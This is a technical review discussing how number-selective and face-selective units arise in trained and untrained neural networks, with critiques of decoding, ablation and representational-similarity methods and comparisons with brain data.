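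They then scanned five people who watched displays of one to seven items, with 20 items as a baseline. In V1 and the next few visual areas, responses rose steadily with number, but only in the parts that cover the items' location. Responses that peaked at a preferred number appeared in later areas and did not depend on location in this way. Aggregate Fourier power predicted the early responses better than the logarithm of number did, and number predicted the tuned responses better than Fourier power did. Both differences were reliable but tiny, about 0.5 and 1 percentage points of variance explained.

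The team also compared its measure, aggregate Fourier power, with 16 published curves from rising units in two networks, Stoianov and Zorzi's and the untrained AlexNet of Kim and colleagues. The measure matched the curves better than log number did. But a simple quadratic curve matched them equally well, and the team did not run the networks on its own pictures. The match makes it plausible, but does not show, that the rising units respond to contrast energy.

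The measure includes stripes only up to the first width at which a dot contributes nothing, and that width depends on the dot's size. Park and Huber object that a visual system would need the dot size in advance to apply this limit. Paul and colleagues concede that the visual system is unlikely to find the limit for each picture, but argue that the total over finer stripes is proportional to the total up to it. That is true for each successive band of stripes, but if the limit on fineness is fixed, more bands fall within it for a larger dot. By the same kind of calculation as before, doubling a dot's diameter would then raise the total by roughly 40%, so the measure would depend on dot size.

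Aggregate Fourier power also rises in proportion to contrast, although perceived number does not. Paul and colleagues suggest dividing by the average contrast of the items. This correction works when all items have the same contrast, but aggregate power became a much less reliable guide to number when contrast varied widely within a display. Item shape also affects aggregate power, with triangles producing more than circles and most stars producing less.

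### Divisive normalisation

Park and Huber built a model with one layer, no training and no random weights. Its filters, like many that Stoianov and Zorzi's network learned, respond to a spot that is brighter than its surroundings. They come in six sizes, from narrower than a single dot to wide enough to cover most of the array, and the model applies each size at every position.

The sum of the rectified filter responses does not depend on the spacing of the dots, because spreading them out raises the response of small filters, whose surrounds no longer overlap neighbouring dots, and lowers the response of large filters, which respond to clusters. The sum still depends as much on dot size as on number, so at this stage the model measures total area.

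The second step is divisive normalisation, in which the response of each unit is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Neurons do something similar in many parts of the brain. If *D<sub>i</sub>* is the filter response of unit *i*, its normalised response is

*R<sub>i</sub>* = *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>γ</sup> / (*c* + Σ*<sub>j</sub>* η*<sub>ij</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*<sup>γ</sup>)

The sum runs over units of all filter sizes. The weight η*<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(−*d<sub>ij</sub>*/ρ) falls with the distance *d<sub>ij</sub>* between two units, and ρ is larger for larger filters. The constant *c* = 1 prevents division by zero, and γ = 2 strengthens large responses relative to small ones.

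For example, if all the units activated by one dot are close enough for η to be about 1, and their values of *D*<sup>γ</sup> add up to *T*, their normalised responses add up to *T*/(1 + *T*). A small dot with a *T* of 10 gives a total of 0.91. A larger dot with a *T* of 20 gives 0.95, only 5% more, whereas adding a second small dot far from the first doubles the total to 1.82. Each separate dot therefore adds about the same amount whatever its size. In the full simulation, with 5 to 20 dots, the effect of number on the total was about nine times that of size and 18 times that of spacing.

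The inhibition in Nasr and colleagues' network has a similar formula but could not do this, because the activity of neighbouring units hardly changed the divisor.

The model also makes some of the same errors as people, who underestimate the number of dots in paired or irregular arrays. Its total was 3% lower for dots in pairs than for ungrouped dots, and 6% lower for irregular arrays than for regular ones, because responses to nearby dots suppress one another. Joining pairs of dots with thin lines lowers people's estimates by up to 20%, but lowered the model's total by only 6%. For tiny, densely packed dots, the model became less sensitive to number and moderately sensitive to size and spacing.

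When the model divided its responses by recent activity as well as by neighbouring activity, it underestimated ten dots by 29% after processing a display of 20. People show the same after-effect. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (2025) reports a matching change in the brain. After people adapted to larger numbers, responses in V1 and later areas rose less steeply with number, and this change was progressively larger in later areas. The early response therefore depends on recent displays as well as on the contrast energy in the current one.

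Both accounts explain how a total that only increases with number can arise without any learning about number. Such a total does not by itself produce units with a preferred numerosity, but it could provide the increasing inputs that those units need. Both accounts also depend on a plain background. In a photograph of a kitchen, the tiles and shelves add so much contrast that total contrast is a poor measure of the number of cups.

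### Realistic objects and scenes

Untrained networks seem to fail once the background is no longer plain. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, tested networks on photorealistic computer-generated scenes with varied objects and surroundings. When a network had been trained to recognise objects, a decoder could recover number from the combined activity of many units, across different objects and scenes. It could not do so with untrained networks, whose responses seemed to reflect low-level statistics of the scene. The team warns against using untrained networks as models of early number abilities.

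This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that an untrained AlexNet can compare dot displays, if that ability rests on cues such as contrast energy. According to Brandes and colleagues, Chapalain's team also found that, in their network, units identified as number-selective with dot pictures carried no usable information about number in the realistic scenes, and that decoding improved when those units were left out.

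Brandes and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about object training. Only 0.39% of the units in their object-trained network passed the number test. These units all preferred between one and six items, and most preferred one. Decoders recovered number poorly from every layer. Two differences in design could account for much of the disagreement. Chapalain's team used six widely spaced numbers, whereas Brandes and colleagues used the 16 from Nasr and colleagues' experiment, which include close pairs such as 28 and 30. Brandes and colleagues point out that a network that represents number only roughly could do well on the first task and badly on the second.

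The second difference concerns the units. Brandes and colleagues kept the rule that a selective unit must show no significant effect of picture set, but this rule is very strict with 16,000 pictures. Their sets also differed more than the usual dot displays. One kept the total area of the objects constant, one let it grow with number, and one contained ten new kinds of object. A unit could fail just because it responded slightly more to bottles than to the new objects. The 0.39% is therefore a poor measure of how much the network represents number.

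The networks trained to classify number had even fewer selective units (0.19% in one that was also trained on objects). They could still classify number in pictures of the new objects, though less accurately than with familiar ones. Accuracy fell most for medium numbers, roughly 6 to 20. Changing how object size related to number reduced accuracy less than changing the objects did, so the networks had not simply learned that small objects mean a large number.

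Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, studied the 1,000 category units in the last layer of a trained AlexNet, using everyday photographs in which people had marked between one and seven objects. The units' average activity rose with the number of objects, presumably because each object partly activates the units of several categories. The team selected 61 units whose activity rose or fell steadily with number and trained a decoder on 28,000 photographs. When two new photographs differed by three objects, the decoder picked the one with more objects 72% of the time.

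Wu and colleagues then altered the photographs to find out what the decoder relied on. When they blacked out the background, accuracy fell to 66%. When they also replaced the objects with patches of noise, accuracy fell to chance, so the decoder was not counting separate regions. When they instead blacked out the objects and left the background intact, the decoder still did better than chance. This may be because some kinds of place usually contain more objects than others, although the black shapes could also have given clues.

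The decoder did better with photographs whose objects closely matched the categories AlexNet had learned. Twelve people who compared the same photographs by eye also did better on these, although the team had excluded five others for unreliable results. The finding links this form of number sense to object recognition. The decoder estimates how many *recognisable* things a photograph contains, so its estimate is not a measure of number independent of what the things are.

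### Separating number from proportion

If object training improves how a network handles number, it should do so when number conflicts with another quantity. Cho and colleagues found this in a task that involved comparing proportions. Only the trained AlexNet beat chance when the picture with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer white dots. They traced the difference to how each network arranges its responses to the two quantities.

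They recorded responses to 18,000 pictures, which covered all 495 combinations of black and white dots with a total between 1 and 30. To find how the fifth layer represents number, they averaged its 43,264 responses over all pictures with one dot, then over all pictures with two, and so on. The 30 averages are points in a space with 43,264 dimensions, and the direction in which they vary most is the number direction. The same procedure with seven levels of proportion gave a plane with two dimensions. The team then took two measurements:

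- **Angle:** the angle between the number direction and the proportion plane, from 0° if the direction lies within the plane to 90° if the two are independent.
- **Overlap:** how far the responses to different combinations of number and proportion overlap within the space that the direction and the plane span, from 0 for fully separate responses to 1 for identical ones.

In untrained AlexNets, the angle averaged 5.8°. A layer that responded mainly to the number of white dots would produce a small angle, because there are more white dots when either the total or the proportion rises. Such a layer would also cause a decoder for proportion to make errors in exactly the conflict cases where the untrained network fails. After training on ImageNet, the angle was 31.6°, and the overlap fell from 0.28 to 0.08.

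The angle rose and the overlap fell in all 12 network designs the team tested, including several transformers. The size of the change varied widely, with the angle going from 0.4° to 24.9° in ResNet-50 but only from 18.1° to 18.8° in one transformer trained on pictures with text. The team had only one network for each of ten designs. In AlexNet, the change also appeared separately in pictures controlled for dot size, for total area and for the extent of the group.

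#### Training without labels or photographs

To find out which part of training matters, Cho and colleagues trained AlexNet in several other ways. Some networks learned without category labels, either by matching altered versions of the same picture or by judging which way up a picture was. Others learned the matching task on artificial images, which ranged from noise to complex computer-generated patterns. Another group of networks learned from labelled photographs that started blurred and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, as an infant's vision does.

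| Training | Angle | Overlap | Exact number decoded | Proportion decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.28 | 21.4% | 69.2% |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.08 | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.57 | 4.9% | 23.9% |
| Photographs that gradually become clearer | 51.9° | 0.08 | 25.4% | 83.2% |
| Photographs, matching task | 46.8° | 0.07 | 21.4% | 78.7% |
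| Photographs, rotation task | 32.6° | 0.10 | 25.1% | 74.7% |
| Noise, matching task | 1.6° | 0.56 | 5.9% | 27.5% |
| Striped gratings, matching task | 35.5° | 0.21 | 18.7% | 57.1% |
| Images with natural colour and frequency statistics, matching task | 39.9° | 0.06 | 21.1% | 77.8% |
| Complex generated patterns, matching task | 58.3° | 0.05 | 20.1% | 81.7% |

The separation does not require category labels or photographs. Training on the complex generated patterns, which contain no objects, produced the largest angle and the smallest overlap. Training on shuffled labels and noise, which give a network nothing general to learn, left number and proportion more entangled than they were in networks with random weights. Training with only some of the labels shuffled gave results in between.

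The table also shows that after training on the matching task with photographs or complex patterns, networks separated number from proportion well, but a decoder could read the exact number from them no better than from an untrained network. Only the decoding of proportion improved. A network can therefore separate number from another quantity without representing number more precisely. Of the nine kinds of training, only three, all with photographs, clearly improved the decoding of exact number.

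#### Does the separation matter?

The team also changed the angle and the overlap directly by editing the recorded responses of one trained network of each design. When they increased the overlap by spreading out the responses within each combination, decoders became less accurate. This result is almost guaranteed, because the edit blurs the categories that the decoder has to tell apart.

Changing the angle by up to 15° hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect how much a decoder's error for one quantity increased when the team removed all variation along the directions of the other. Geometry also predicts much of this effect. Removing the proportion plane removes 99% of the variation along the number direction at an angle of 5.8°, 73% at 31.6° and 28% at 58.3°. In the unedited AlexNets, removing the proportion plane raised the average error in number by 3.2 steps before training and 2.0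 after. Removing the number direction harmed the reading of proportion slightly more after training than before.

Results are also mixed for pictures in which number and proportion conflict. When two pictures differed by only one dot, training raised AlexNet's accuracy at choosing the larger number from 58% to 68% if proportion conflicted with number, and from 57% to 71% if it agreed. Most of the gain therefore looks like a general increase in precision. Although their responses overlapped heavily, the networks trained on noise were right in 72.5% of the cases where the number of white dots conflicted with proportion, compared with 60.6% for the networks trained on photographs. The noise-trained networks scored only 52.3% when the two cues agreed. Cho and colleagues could not explain the exception and conclude that performance depends on more than the arrangement of responses.

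### Number in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, give a more direct test of whether information about number reaches a network's output. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models, released between 2021 and 2025, on 10,800 computer-generated pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. The models had to choose among 12 numbers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Four models scored between 71% and 84%, and the other three scored between 16% and 27%.

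Accuracy varied far more between models than between kinds of picture. Squeezing the objects into a limited area, which makes them denser as their number grows, had no reliable effect. Keeping the objects' total area constant made the models slightly more accurate overall, and the weaker ones considerably more accurate. A few large objects may have been easier to detect, or the models may have used object size as a clue, because larger objects in those pictures always meant a smaller number. The four better models were right 95% of the time for one to four objects, 86% for 5 to 20, and 52% for larger numbers. Every model tended to underestimate numbers above 50.

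Fu and colleagues trained linear decoders on the internal responses of each stage to locate the failures. The decoders could already read number from the early layers of the image-processing part in both strong and weak models. In the later layers of the language part, the information persisted in the better models but quickly degraded in the weaker ones. The team concludes that the models differ mainly in how they turn visual information into an answer.

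The decoders, however, were trained on pictures of plain dots of constant size, in which total area is proportional to number. A decoder using only total area would have done just as well, so the early layers may encode area rather than number. Training the same decoders on the pictures with constant total area and testing them on those with constant dot size would help to distinguish the two.

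## Whether the units matter to what the network can do

A decoder could extract number-related information from the early layers of the weaker vision-language models, yet those models usually gave wrong answers about number. A network's internal responses can therefore contain information that hardly affects its output. The same may be true of the responses of face-selective and number-selective units.

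### Correlation, decoding and dependence

Researchers make three claims about such units, and each needs its own test. To show that a unit's response *correlates* with a category, they compare its responses to different pictures. To show that a decoder can *use* the response, they train the decoder and test it on new pictures. To show that the network *depends* on the unit, they ablate (silence) it, usually by fixing its output at zero, and measure which errors the network then makes.

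Suppose a unit responds only to faces, but every weight from it to the next layer is zero. A decoder could use its response to detect faces, yet silencing it would not change the network's output. By contrast, a unit that responds equally to every picture is useless to a decoder, but later layers may have adapted to its constant output during training, and silencing it would then shift their summed inputs.

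It is especially hard to test whether an untrained network depends on these units, because its output layer has random weights and its outputs are arbitrary both before and after ablation. Researchers have to add a trained decoder before they can measure a drop in performance, and they are then measuring how much the decoder depends on the units.

### What a decoder adds to random responses

A decoder can succeed with random responses because it learns how to combine them. For example, suppose three units respond only above two, four and eight items, and their responses grow by 1 each time the number doubles. None is tuned to a particular number, but a weighted sum of their responses can be.

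| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A (above two) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unit B (above four) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit C (above eight) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A − 2B + C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B − 2C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row detects four items and the fifth detects eight, using the same units with different weights. A decoder learns those weights from labelled pictures. The detector for four items therefore depends on the labels and the decoder's training as well as on the units.

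Baek and colleagues trained a decoder on all 43,264 responses from an untrained network's last layer, using only 80 training pictures. With so many more responses than pictures, a weighted sum of the responses can usually reproduce any labels on the training pictures, even random ones, so only the decoder's accuracy on new pictures is informative.

If a decoder trained on the output of the random layers classifies new pictures accurately, those layers have preserved a difference that was already in the pixels. This does not mean the network can detect faces, since the network itself does not use the difference. To measure what the random layers contribute, researchers can train the same decoder directly on the pixels and see how much worse it does.

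### Silencing the units tuned to zero

In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder ablated number-selective units in a network trained on objects. Of the 3,939 units that passed the number test with zero to four dots, about 20% responded most to an empty picture. A decoder trained on the responses of the number-selective units correctly identified the number of dots in 84.6% of new pictures, compared with 20% for guessing.

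They then silenced all the zero-tuned units without retraining the decoder, which became significantly worse at recognising empty pictures. When they instead silenced the same number of randomly chosen units tuned to other numbers, the decoder recognised empty pictures as well as before but did worse with one to four dots. Silencing all the units tuned to any one of those numbers also made the decoder worse at recognising that number.

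The losses are specific, but we should expect much of this pattern from any decoder that adds up weighted responses. Such a decoder calculates a score for each answer *c*,

*s<sub>c</sub>* = Σ*ᵢ* *w<sub>ci</sub>rᵢ* + *b<sub>c</sub>*

where *rᵢ* is the response of unit *i*, *w<sub>ci</sub>* is the weight the decoder has learned for it and *b<sub>c</sub>* is a constant. Silencing unit *i* changes the score by −*w<sub>ci</sub>rᵢ*, so the effect depends on both the weight and the unit's activity at that moment. Zero-tuned units are most active when the picture is empty, and training tends to give them positive weights for the answer "zero". Removing them is almost bound to lower that score for empty pictures. Units tuned to other numbers are below their peak when the picture is empty, so silencing them will usually remove less.

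The control group therefore matched the zero-tuned units in number but probably not in activity. A stricter control would use units that are as active as the zero-tuned units for empty pictures but respond about as strongly to dots. The decoder also received input only from units that had passed the number test, so the experiment cannot show whether those units are more useful than the other 90% of the layer. It does establish that a decoder trained on zero-tuned units relies on them. The ablation did not test whether the units matter for naming objects, which was the network's own task.

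### Choosing units by their usefulness

In *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong, Noei and Karami (2024) first looked for the units that together best represent number, then checked whether these were the units that pass the number test. They used two networks, CORnet-Z and CORnet-S, whose four main layers are named after the visual brain areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). Each network came in three versions: untrained, trained on ImageNet, and trained to distinguish ten numbers between 6 and 29.

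The team tested each layer with 32 kinds of dot picture, which combined four numbers of dots with different dot sizes and field sizes. They measured the difference between the layer's responses to each pair of kinds as 1 minus the correlation between them. They then compared these differences with the distances between the numbers on a logarithmic scale, which they used in place of human judgements of how similar the numbers are.

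To find the useful units, the researchers removed each one in turn and measured how much worse the differences between the layer's responses then matched the distances between numbers. They ranked the units by this drop in match, added them back starting with the most important, and kept the set that gave the best match. This is a form of pruning, which means removing parts of a network that contribute little.

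Truong and colleagues concluded that number-selective units are not critical to how a population of units represents number, partly because pruning often kept units that were not number-selective. Truong's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), includes the study and gives the counts. The last column below is calculated from these counts and shows the overlap expected if pruning had kept the same number of units at random.

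| Network, training and layer | Kept by pruning | Number-selective | In both groups | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S, ImageNet, IT | 66 | 126 | 0 | 0.25 |
| CORnet-Z, ImageNet, IT | 6,074 | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| CORnet-Z, ImageNet, V4 | 32,264 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| CORnet-S, number, V4 | 16,444 | 62 | 0 | 16 |

In the IT layer of the ImageNet-trained CORnet-S, the lack of overlap between the number-selective units and the units kept by pruning is uninformative, because two random groups of these sizes would rarely share a unit. In the V4 layer of CORnet-Z, pruning kept all 13 number-selective units, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000. In the V4 layer of the number-trained CORnet-S, it kept none of 62, far fewer than expected by chance. The overlaps therefore show that the importance of number-selective units varies between layers and networks, not that the units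 are generally unimportant.

The units kept by pruning also matched the distances between numbers better than the full layer did. They could not have done worse, because they were the best set found while adding units back until the full layer was restored. The number-selective units, which never exceeded 0.4% of the layer, did worse than the full layer in 8 of 22 comparisons and at least as well in the other 14.

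Removing one unit at a time can also hide the importance of units that duplicate each other, because removing either one changes little while the other remains. Removing both might do real damage. No network performed a task in this analysis, so a poor match with the logarithmic distances does not measure how many errors a network would make without the units.

Networks that perform a task provide better evidence that a network can represent number without tuned units. For example, the networks of Brandes and colleagues classify number although fewer than 0.2% of their units are number-selective.

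### When a network learns number

If the number units that appear after object training are the basis of a number sense, a network that later learns number should build on them. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, using a version of CORnet-S that had learned to recognise objects. They trained it to identify the number of dots, from one to nine, in pictures balanced so that no single cue, such as area or density, consistently varied with number.

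Before this training, the network named the right number 13.1% of the time, against 11% for guessing. It reached 77.0% after one pass through the training pictures and 99.6% after 50. The initial accuracy is a poor measure of how much the network's responses depended on number, because a network trained only on objects has not learned to connect its responses to the names of numbers. A trained decoder might have done much better with the same responses.

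In the last layer before the output, a unit's preferred number before number training was a poor guide to its preference afterward. About 6% of units in this layer were number-selective before training. Only 2.9% of these kept their preferred number, while 17% switched to another and 80% stopped being selective. Among the units that stayed selective, about 15% kept their number, not much more than the 11% expected if preferences had been assigned at random among the nine numbers. When Mistry and colleagues included units that responded to both number and the type of picture, 13.6% kept their preferred number and 86% switched.

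Preferences lasted better in earlier layers. In the second layer, 17.2% of the selective units kept their number and 27% switched.

Mistry and colleagues then took the last layer's persistent units, which had kept their preferred number, and cut their connections to the output. Accuracy stayed at 99.7%. When they instead cut all the other connections to the output, accuracy fell to 25%. They conclude that the persistent units are not critical for classifying number.

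The conclusion is probably right, but the group contained only about 50 units, or 0.2% of a layer of roughly 25,000, and a network could lose almost any group that small without a noticeable effect. The 25% accuracy is also more than twice the rate for guessing, even though the network had learned the output weights of these 50 units together with those of thousands of others. To judge whether the persistent units contribute more or less than others, we would need the same two figures for random groups of 50.

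Silencing units after training also can't show whether they helped the network learn. They might help early in training and then become redundant. Researchers could test this by silencing all the number-selective units before number training and checking whether the network learns more slowly than one with the same number of other units silenced.

### Networks trained on faces and objects together

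Ablation gives clearer results when a network has been trained on the ability being tested. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* by Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), a single network trained to recognise both faces and objects largely separated the two tasks. Its early layers served both, while its final stages included components dedicated to faces. The team found similar separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

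Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, tested this network, which had learned to name 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. They ranked whole channels in the last convolutional layer by how much silencing them harmed each task, and called the top 20% for each task face-specific or object-specific. Silencing the face-specific channels reduced accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and silencing the object-specific channels reduced accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%.

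Large losses were expected, because the channels were chosen by how much silencing them hurt performance. The more interesting result is that the two tasks relied on distinct groups of channels, although the network could have used the same ones for both.

The word "spontaneously" in the title of the 2022 study refers to this separation. Nancy Kanwisher, a co-author, said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." But the network's training included faces labeled by person. The study shows that a network trained on faces may devote part of its capacity to them. It offers no evidence that face-selective units arise without face training, or that such units would be useful if they did.

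Miao and Dobs also retrained the network after silencing the face-specific channels. Accuracy on faces returned to its original level or higher, even when those channels stayed silent throughout retraining. The network recovered in the same way when both the face-specific and the object-specific channels stayed silent.

A network can therefore depend heavily on certain channels and still learn to do without them. The network did not seem to recover by repurposing its object-specific channels, because silencing those after retraining harmed object recognition about as much as before. Miao and Dobs did not identify the channels that took over, so the recovered ability may depend on a new specialised group or be spread across the layer.

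### Silencing face units in a network without labels

The closest test of spontaneous face units used a network trained without labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs to respond similarly to altered versions of the same picture. They used a standard set of pictures from brain-imaging research to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. These units remained selective for the same categories in a second set of pictures, while units found the same way in an untrained AlexNet did not.

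To measure what the trained network could recognise, the team froze it and trained a linear decoder on its second-to-last layer to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The correct category was among the decoder's top five guesses for 61.5% of pictures. They then silenced all the face-selective units in every layer and repeated the test with the same decoder.

The categories that lost the most accuracy included several dog breeds, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. The team chose those categories with one set of pictures and measured the loss with another, so chance did not inflate the figure. When the team silenced the scene-selective units instead, accuracy on the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points.

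This is good evidence that face-selective units can matter in a network trained without face labels. It also shows that the name "face-selective" may misdescribe a unit's role. ImageNet has no category for faces but many for dogs, and much of what the units contribute in this network seems to be telling dogs apart. That fits the suspicion that some face units in object-trained networks actually detect animal heads.

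Prince and colleagues found that silencing a group of units generally reduced accuracy more for categories that normally activated those units more strongly. Across the four groups of units, the correlation between activity and change in accuracy averaged −0.57. When they silenced random groups with the same number of units in each layer, the drop in accuracy hardly varied between categories and the correlation almost disappeared.

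Random groups are a useful control, but they differ from face units in more than selectivity. The units in a random group have many different preferences, so silencing them removes some activity from every category. Face units have similar preferences, so silencing them removes a lot of activity from a few categories. By the equation for a decoder's score, losing more activity tends to do more harm, whatever the units respond to. The experiment therefore shows that groups of similarly tuned units matter for the categories that activate them. Silencing groups that are tuned just as similarly, but to something else such as round yellow objects, would show whether faces are special.

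#### Overall accuracy can hide the damage

Between 2018 and 2020, general ablation studies by Ari Morcos, Bolei Zhou, Matthew Leavitt and their colleagues reached conflicting conclusions about whether selective units matter more than others. The choice of measure alone can produce such a disagreement. If silencing some units lowers accuracy by 53.2 points in each of ten categories out of 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.5 points. Overall accuracy therefore makes the silenced units look dispensable, even though they are close to essential for recognising those ten categories.

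The effect of an ablation also depends on how many units are silenced. Other units can often compensate for the loss of one, as in the example of two identical units, so silencing a single unit may have no effect even though the group is important. Prince and colleagues silenced whole groups, and Miao and Dobs silenced a fifth of the channels in a layer, which is one reason they found such large losses in performance.

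### An ablation with matched controls

To find out whether selectivity itself makes units important, researchers would have to compare selective units with several equally large groups of other units from the same layers.

| Units silenced | Explanation the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Random units | Losing any units of this number does the same harm |
| Units equally active for faces, but no less active for other pictures | The harm comes from losing activity, not selectivity |
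| Units equally selective for another category, such as flowers | Any coherent group does the same harm to faces |

The equally active units are the most important addition. They should match the face units in average response to the test faces and in the size of their outgoing weights, since the effect of silencing a unit depends on both. If silencing them harms recognition of pictures with faces just as much, there is no reason to think that face selectivity matters.

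Researchers should select the units on one set of pictures and measure the damage on another. They should also repeat the ablation with each unit fixed at its average response instead of zero. This removes the unit's information about the picture but keeps its average contribution to later layers, so a loss of accuracy can't come merely from a shift in those layers' total input. Silencing 1%, 5% and then 20% of a layer would show whether smaller ablations have little effect because the remaining units duplicate the silenced ones.

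For faces, researchers could test an ordinary object-trained network using its own output, without adding a decoder, because Yang and colleagues marked the faces in every ImageNet picture. Within a category such as harmonicas, they could compare how much silencing units harms classification of pictures with and without a face. If the network uses its face units to detect faces, silencing them should do more harm when a face is present, and this difference should be larger than for any control group.

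An object-trained network has no output for number, so number-selective units need a different test. Researchers could, for example, use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about the number of objects in a picture. They could silence the number-selective units in its image-processing part and check whether its answers about number get worse while its answers about colour or shape do not.

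An untrained network would still need a decoder, trained once before the ablation and again after it. If the second decoder does as well as the first, the silenced units held no information that the rest of the layer lacked. This is the likely outcome for faces, because Baek and colleagues' decoders detected faces about as well from units selective for horns or chairs as from face-selective units.

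## Whether networks and brains converge on the same categories

An ablation can show that one network depends on its face-selective units, but another network might perform the same task with quite different units. Showing that many networks and brains converge requires evidence that the same features keep appearing in systems that developed separately.

### What would count as convergence

Similar tuning curves are not enough to establish that networks and brains converge on the same categories, because the criterion used to select units or the similarity of neighbouring pictures can produce them. The feature should also recur when researchers change the starting weights, the architecture and the training task.

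Recurrence is easy to find if it only means that every network has at least one unit that passes the test. Suppose each of the 43,264 units in AlexNet's fifth layer has a one in 5,000 chance of passing for an arbitrary category. A network would then have about nine such units on average, and if the units were independent, fewer than one network in 5,000 would have none. Researchers therefore need to compare faces with arbitrary categories whose pictures are as numerous and as similar to one another as the face pictures. In Baek and colleagues' random networks, 16 other categories had more selective units than faces did.

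The feature should also lie along single units, since it could be present in a layer without any unit being tuned to it. Suppose unit A responds with 1 if a picture contains a face and 0 if it does not, and unit B does the same for greenery. A second network has these units instead:

C = (A + B) / √2 and D = (A − B) / √2

The distance between the responses to any two pictures is the same in both networks, and a decoder can recover the face signal from the second network as (C + D)/√2. But C responds equally to a face alone and to greenery alone, and D responds equally to a picture with both and to a picture with neither. The second network therefore has the information about faces but no face-selective unit of the first kind.

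Many standard measures of similarity compare only distances or decoding, so they cannot tell apart two networks that represent the same features but mix them differently across their units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), by Khosla and Williams, proposes a measure that is sensitive to the tuning of single neurons. Such stricter measures can err in the other direction, because they give these two networks a low score even though both represent the same features.

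### Why random networks agree with one another

Two networks with separately drawn random weights can agree closely although neither has learned anything. Let *w* be a filter whose weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let *x* and *y* be two image patches at an angle θ to each other. The average product of the filter's rectified responses to them is

E[max(0, *w*·*x*) max(0, *w*·*y*)] = (σ²‖*x*‖‖*y*‖ / 2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

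The right-hand side depends on the patches but not on the particular draw of weights. A layer with many filters averages over many draws, so both networks end up with nearly the same similarities between pictures. The difference shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of filters. Small filters and pooling, which most of these networks share, increase the agreement because they discard the same details of position. This averaging doesn't apply to single units, so a unit in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

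*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* measures this kind of agreement. The researchers showed 162 vision networks 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similarly each network responded to every pair of photographs. They then broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight. Finally, they matched dimensions one to one between networks and scored the matches from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical).

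| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Random noise with trained networks | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels with trained networks | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks with trained networks | 0.047 |
| Trained networks with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |

The untrained networks, which covered 79 architectures, agreed with one another about as well as the trained ones did. The comparison is rough because some trained networks had narrow tasks, such as removing noise from pictures. Still, agreement between networks doesn't prove that they have learned the same thing. The dimensions that the untrained networks shared also differed from those that the trained networks shared, as the score of 0.047 indicates.

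The dimensions that trained networks share most widely are easier for people to interpret than the rarer ones. Volunteers looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least across networks, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Most of the widely shared dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by meaning, for example as animals or food.

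Trained networks with more widely shared dimensions also predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. The correlation between the two measures was 0.74 across trained networks and 0.06 across untrained ones. This is evidence that training, and not just a common design, makes networks more similar to brains.

The comparison with human judgements gave a less clear result. People saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, and the researchers predicted their choices from each network's dimensions. Predictions from untrained networks were right 35.2% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, compared with 43.8% for trained networks. But the untrained networks that shared more dimensions with one another gave better predictions (correlation 0.67), so a little of the agreement with people may come from the architecture and the pictures.

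The training pictures seem to matter too. Among four networks that differed only in their training data, the one trained on faces alone shared the least with other networks (0.056), while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The test photographs showed objects, which puts a face-trained network at a disadvantage, but the result provides no evidence that training on faces produces the features that networks have in common.

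### Units that recur across trained networks

These dimensions describe a whole layer, but in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and others looked for matches between single channels. They used three networks that generate images and five that analyse them. The analysing networks had been trained with labels, with captions or with neither. A generator produced 1,600 images, which the analysing networks then processed. The team correlated the responses of each channel in the generator with those of each channel in the analysing networks, across all images and positions. They kept a pair if each channel was among the other's five closest matches.

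The channels that matched across all the networks in a comparison typically formed about 50 groups. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photos, the groups included channels for the fish and for a person's head, hand and shirt, as well as for contours, shading and skin tone.

The method requires no minimum correlation for a match. The two channels with the highest correlation are always each other's closest match, so the procedure will find a match between any two networks, even random ones. A match across several networks is harder to get by chance, but the study included no untrained networks for comparison. The method also relied on correlations between things that usually occur together. In one picture, for example, matched channels responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue was not visible.

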